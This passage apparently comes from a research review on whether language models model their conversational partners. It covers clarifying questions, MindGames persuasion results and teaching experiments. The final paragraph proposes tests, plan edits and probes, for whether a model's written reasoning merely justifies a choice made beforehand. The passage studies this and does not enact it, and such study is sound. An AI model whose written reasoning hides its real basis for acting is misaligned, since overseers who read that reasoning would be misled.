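A model that rarely asks clarifying questions might not represent its uncertainty about the user, or might represent it without acting on it. The results on ambiguous questions favour the second explanation, since the models could identify the ambiguity when the prompt mentioned it. Training may be part of the reason. If raters mark down replies that ask a question first, and the penalty is larger than the 0.12 in the example, training will teach a model to guess even when it could ask the right question. Rarely asking is therefore weak evidence that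 a model does not represent its partner. Well-chosen questions would be better evidence that it does, especially if the model stopped asking once the user had supplied the information in passing.

### Plans written out in reasoning

A model can draw on a plan it writes out before replying as it would on any other text, but such a plan isn't latent. In the first MindGames study, the prompt told every model to plan its messages in writing. In the revealed condition, GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% of games or fewer, while DeepSeek-R1 won about 70% and o1-preview won 78%. The last two were trained to reason at length. Writing a plan first therefore isn't enough, but long reasoning, or the training behind it, seems to help a model work out which facts will change its partner's mind when it already has a description of that mind.

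In the hidden condition, all the models did about equally badly. Likewise, reasoning models didn't consistently beat others on *ClarifyMT-Bench*. More reasoning helps a model use the information it has, but it can't supply information the model could get only by asking.

Models also don't necessarily act on an accurate written description of their partner. In a second teaching experiment, Harootonian and colleagues had models list three links the learner probably didn't know before choosing which one to reveal. The models mostly listed plausible links. The same exercise improves people's teaching, even after they stop doing it, but it didn't reliably improve the models' teaching and sometimes made it worse. Some models did worse even when they had written the list immediately before choosing. Many models already scored close to the ideal, which could explain why they didn't improve but not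 why some got worse.

This matters for systems that make a model write down its partner's state of mind. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuasive agent that infers the other person's beliefs, desires and intentions step by step. Writing these down makes the inference explicit, as in OSCAR's model of the user. But OSCAR's planner had to use that model, whereas a language model can generate its reply from the conversation without using what it wrote down.

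Researchers could test whether a model follows its written plan by editing only the plan. In the teaching task, they could change which link is listed as unknown to the learner. If the model still reveals the original link, it chose that link from the learner's route, not from its notes. In MindGames, they could change a note that the target likes safety to one that it dislikes safety. OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of o1-preview or o3, so outside researchers would need an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. They could then also train a probe to predict the model's choice before the reasoning starts. If the probe beat a simple predictor given the same prompt, and the choice stayed the same after edits to the plan, the model would be using its written reasoning to justify a decision it had already made.
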